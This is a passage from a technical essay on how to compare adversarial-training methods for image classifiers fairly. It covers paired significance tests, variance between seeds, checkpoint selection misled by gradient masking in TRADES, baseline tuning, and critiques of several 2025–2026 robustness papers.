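| Report the best and the final checkpoint | Mistaking less overfitting for a higher peak | Cutout ended almost 7 points ahead, but its peak was no higher |
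| Tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method | Beating a badly trained baseline | A weight decay of 0.0002 instead of 0.0005 cost plain PGD training 3.5 points |
| Match the network, training data and perturbation limit | Crediting the method with the effect of size or data | A million generated images added 9.0 points |
| Train each method several times | Reporting a lucky run | Ten plain PGD runs had a spread of 0.23 points |
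| Finish with a strong attack | Rewarding a method for obstructing the attack | Feature scattering fell from 60.6% to 36.6% |
| Report clean accuracy beside robust accuracy | Presenting a trade as a gain | A larger training limit added 1.0 point of robust accuracy and cost 1.25 points of clean accuracy |

A fair comparison also gives both methods the same number of chances to score well by luck. If a team tries ten equally robust variants of its method and keeps the one with the highest test score, and the spread between runs is 0.23 points, the winner will score about 0.35 points above the average by chance. A baseline that the team trained only once gets no such advantage. The team can avoid this bias by choosing the settings on validation images, then retraining both methods with new random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the images) and reporting only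 those runs.

### When is a one-point gain believable?

Suppose a new method reaches 51.8% robust accuracy and the early-stopped baseline reaches 50.8%. Each figure comes from a single network, tested with the same strong attack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

The usual formula for sampling error gives each score a standard error of 0.5 points. If the networks had been tested on two separate sets of 10,000 images, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 0.7 points. A one-point lead would then be 1.4 standard errors, and two equally robust networks would show a gap at least that large about one time in six.

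The networks faced the same images, though, so a paired test can do better. As with two checkpoints scored on one validation set, only the images they disagree on affect the lead. Let b be the number of images that only the new network gets right, c the number that only the baseline gets right, and n the number of test images. Then

$$\text{lead} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

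This is the idea behind McNemar's test. The same one-point lead can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the networks disagree.

| Images they disagree on | Only the new network right | Only the baseline right | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 200 | 0.22 points | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 450 | 0.32 points | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 1,050 | 950 | 0.45 points | 2.2 |
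| 5,000 | 2,550 | 2,450 | 0.71 points | 1.4 |

If the networks' errors were unrelated, the results would roughly match the last row, and pairing would gain nothing. Two networks with the same architecture and training images probably fail on many of the same hard images and disagree much less often. The test needs no extra training or attacks, only a saved record of which images each network got right.

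A paired test compares two networks, but the claim is about two methods. Retraining either method with another seed would give a slightly different score. Gowal and colleagues found a spread of 0.23 points over ten runs of plain PGD training on a WRN-28-10. For a smaller ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues report 0.37 points over three runs in *Robust Alignment*. If these are standard deviations and both methods vary equally, one method's average must exceed the other's by the following amounts to pass a t-test at the usual 5% level.

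| Runs of each method | Lead needed, spread of 0.23 | Lead needed, spread of 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 points | 1.59 points |
| 3 | 0.52 points | 0.84 points |
| 5 | 0.34 points | 0.54 points |
| 10 | 0.22 points | 0.35 points |

Three runs of each method are enough to detect a one-point lead at the smaller spread. Five are safer at the larger spread, because a true one-point gain will sometimes come out below 0.84 points in a given set of runs.

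More runs can't remove the error that comes from the test images. Suppose the networks disagree on 1,000 images and the spread between seeds is 0.23 points. With three runs of each method, the standard error from the seeds is 0.19 points. Combining this with the 0.32 points from the images (as the square root of the sum of squares) gives 0.37 points, so the one-point lead is 2.7 standard errors. Ten runs of each method raise that only to 3.0. This calculation is cautious because it counts some of the variation between seeds in both errors. Without pairing, even an unlimited number of runs would leave the lead at 1.4 standard errors.

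The extra runs are feasible for small networks. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports that plain PGD training of a ResNet-18 took 2.34 hours on one consumer graphics card. Three runs each of the baseline and an equally fast new method would take about 14 hours.

Even a real gain of one point in robust accuracy may not be progress. If the new method has 83.6% clean accuracy, plain PGD training with a training limit of 9.6/255 matches it on both clean and robust accuracy. It also takes more runs to measure a difference in clean accuracy than one in robust accuracy. In the ten runs by Gowal and colleagues, clean accuracy had a spread of 1.20 points, five times that of robust accuracy. With three runs of each method, the difference in average clean accuracy would have a standard error of about one point, so a reported loss of one point could really be zero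 or three.

### How a weak attack can pick a misleading checkpoint

Gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead the attack, can make PGD rank checkpoints wrongly. Even if masking affects only a few of a run's 200 checkpoints, those few can get the highest validation scores, and a rule that keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint will then select one of them. Adding validation images doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy against the misled attack.

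A weak attack can overstate robustness. Gowal and colleagues trained a large MART network with extra images, and its accuracy fell from 71.08% under 20-step PGD to 60.63% under stronger attacks, so about one in seven of the images that seemed robust were not. They describe this as an extreme case of a moderate tendency in MART, and recommend strong attacks on the validation images as well as the test images.

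In their comparison of six combinations of training loss and training attack, the ranking depended on the attack used for testing. Plain cross-entropy with a margin-based attack came first under a 40-step PGD test, at 54.72%, but dropped to fifth under the stronger attacks, at 48.79%. Ordinary PGD training fell less, from 53.87% to 50.80%.

These figures compare finished networks, so they don't show what happened during checkpoint selection. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with TRADES for 200 epochs, changing only the random seed between runs, and kept the checkpoint from each run with the best PGD-10 accuracy on validation images. Their main setting used a penalty weight β of 3, batches of 256 images and a constant learning rate of 0.1. Some runs, which they call unstable,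 had higher PGD-10 accuracy than the normal runs but much lower AutoAttack accuracy.

| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A researcher who trained both networks and kept the one with the higher PGD-10 score would have chosen the one that is about half as robust. Its clean accuracy is also higher, so checking that would not have revealed the mistake. The clearest sign of a problem is that Square Attack beats a gradient-based attack by 16 points, which should not happen because Square Attack doesn't use gradients.

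Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least 8 points above its Square Attack accuracy. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Penalty weight β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The problem has been traced to the TRADES penalty, which the network can lower by becoming hard to attack with gradients instead of becoming robust. In one unstable run, accuracy on attacked training images briefly rose above accuracy on clean ones, which suggests that the attack was making the images easier to classify.

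The usual TRADES results on CIFAR-10 are not in much doubt, because only one of 18 runs was unstable, and it used a β of 1 instead of the usual 6. The constant learning rate may also have made the main CIFAR-100 setting less stable than normal practice. With learning rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150, none of three runs at a β of 3 was unstable.

All three were unstable at a β of 1, even with the cuts, which matters to anyone who varies β to map the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Lowering β from 6 to 1 raised average clean accuracy from 55.7% to 62.7%. Robust accuracy fell only from 29.4% to 28.8% under PGD-10, but it fell from 24.4% to 4.8% under AutoAttack.

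A weak test can also make the robustness lost in a trade-off look smaller than it is in plain PGD training. Pang and colleagues tried ending the training attack soon after it succeeded. One version raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered its PGD-10 accuracy by only 0.4 points, but it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test, by 2.5 points.

Li and colleagues propose a check that adds little computation, because it reuses the validation attack's gradients. If δ is the perturbation that PGD ends with and g is the gradient of the loss there, they compute

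$$\text{FOSC} = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 - \langle \delta, g \rangle$$

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) estimates how much further the loss could rise within the permitted limit if the gradient stayed the same. Suppose a single colour value has a limit of 8 and a gradient of 0.1. If PGD ends 8 above the original value, FOSC is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so by this estimate the attack cannot raise the loss any further. If it ends 3 above, FOSC is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which suggests that the attack has not converged.

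Their procedure accepts a new best checkpoint only if its FOSC is below a threshold. When the value is too high, it also adds random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, to push the network out of the unstable state. On the seeds that had been unstable, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs. But unlike the threshold, which affects only checkpoint selection, the noise changes the training method.

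FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it misses that form of masking. A more general safeguard is to run Square Attack or all of AutoAttack on the validation images for the few highest-scoring checkpoints, and discard any whose accuracy drops sharply. A 16-point gap is easy to see with 1,000 images.

### Examples from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers follow only some of these rules. The three in the table all use PGD-10 to choose checkpoints and also report AutoAttack results, but they may not be typical of the field.

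| Paper | Images used to choose the checkpoint | How the baselines got their settings | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and Lee | Validation set | Values recommended in each method's own paper | Not given in the main comparison |
| *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* | Not specified | Same training settings for all methods | Not given |
| *Robust Alignment* | Not specified | Settings from Pang and colleagues, with the original penalty weights | Given, over three runs |

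Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, propose DDG, a one-step method that uses weaker attacks on images the network is unsure of. They report both the best and the final checkpoint, which shows that DDG loses little robustness at the end of training. Its lead over TDAT, an earlier one-step method, depends on the attack used for evaluation. On CIFAR-10, DDG's best checkpoint is about four points ahead under PGD-10 (60.44% to 56.36%) but only two test images ahead under AutoAttack (48.08% to 48.06%). Two other one-step methods score higher than both under AutoAttack. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this but still describe DDG as the most robust across nearly all attacks.

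*Robust Alignment* reports results over three runs, which helps in judging small differences. On a ResNet-18, its method RAAT reached 47.94 ± 0.25% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.72 ± 0.22% for Cons-AT, the strongest of four retrained baselines. If the spreads are standard deviations, this 0.22-point lead is only about 1.1 standard errors, too small to establish a gain. RAAT's 1.2-point lead over plain PGD training is much more convincing, at about 4.6 standard errors.

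Wang and colleagues also recognised that it would be unfair to compare a method built on simple PGD training with the many leading methods that include extras such as weight averaging. They therefore added RAAT's mechanism to the code of one such method, ReBAT. The combination reached 51.65% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 50.72% for ReBAT alone. This tests the mechanism better than comparing complete methods does, although that table gives no spread for the 0.93-point gain.

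You and Lee replace the training loss with an upper bound on it. With plain PGD training, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.33% to 49.91% and lowered clean accuracy from 81.53% to 80.24%. The gain in robust accuracy is large compared with the usual spread between runs, but part of it may have come from giving up clean accuracy. TRADES, in the same table, had higher AutoAttack accuracy (50.16%) and clean accuracy (82.11%), though it took 3.50 hours to train instead of 2.64. For some of the one-step methods, the new loss changed AutoAttack accuracy by less than 0.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance with a single run.

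### Can one recipe suit every method?

Giving every method identical settings can penalise those that need different ones. Pang and colleagues found that several activation functions, including ELU and tanh, did much worse at the usual weight decay of 0.0005, so they tested these at 0.00005. They also warned that benchmarks built from released code or checkpoints can underrate effective methods trained with poor settings. When Wang and colleagues varied the penalty weight, TRADES and MART did best at about 6 to 8, while Cons-AT and RAAT did best between 1 and 3, so a single shared value would handicap one pair or the other.

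A training recipe that works on one network can fail completely on another. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset. TRADES reached 48.28% under AutoAttack on a pre-activation ResNet-18, but exactly 18.64% on an ordinary ResNet-18, with or without an attack and with no variation between seeds. A network that gives every image the same answer would produce this pattern. On a Wide ResNet, TRADES averaged 38.00% with a spread of 13.76 points, which fits two runs near 47.7% and one that collapsed to 18.64%. These averages don't show that TRADES is a weak method, since plain PGD training reached between 47% and 51% on all four networks and TRADES was close behind whenever it trained properly.

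A fairer comparison gives every method the same network, data, perturbation limit, selection rule and final attack, and the same number of trial runs to tune its own weight decay, learning rate and penalty weight on validation images. If the best value lies at the edge of the range searched, the search should continue beyond it. Also reporting each method's result under a shared recipe shows how much the method depends on its tuning.

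Trying every combination of three weight decays and three learning rates takes nine runs, or about 21 hours per method at the speed You and Lee report for plain PGD training. Twelve methods would take more than ten days on one graphics card, and repeating runs with different seeds, adding datasets or using larger networks would take longer.

Teymourian and colleagues compromised by using the baselines' original settings on established datasets and adjusting them for new ones. They report spending at least as much time tuning many of the baselines as tuning their own method. They tuned mainly on two networks with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ran some trials on PathMNIST, and then fixed the settings for other datasets. They kept one set of values for their own method throughout. They argue that a fast method that needs extensive tuning defeats its purpose, because one could use the same computation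 for PGD training.

That argument is persuasive for methods promoted for their speed, whose reported training time should include the search. It is weaker for a method meant to raise the best achievable robustness, because a user may be happy to do the tuning once. A team that can't tune every method should at least tune early-stopped PGD training and the strongest competitor, and mark the remaining figures as coming from the original papers.
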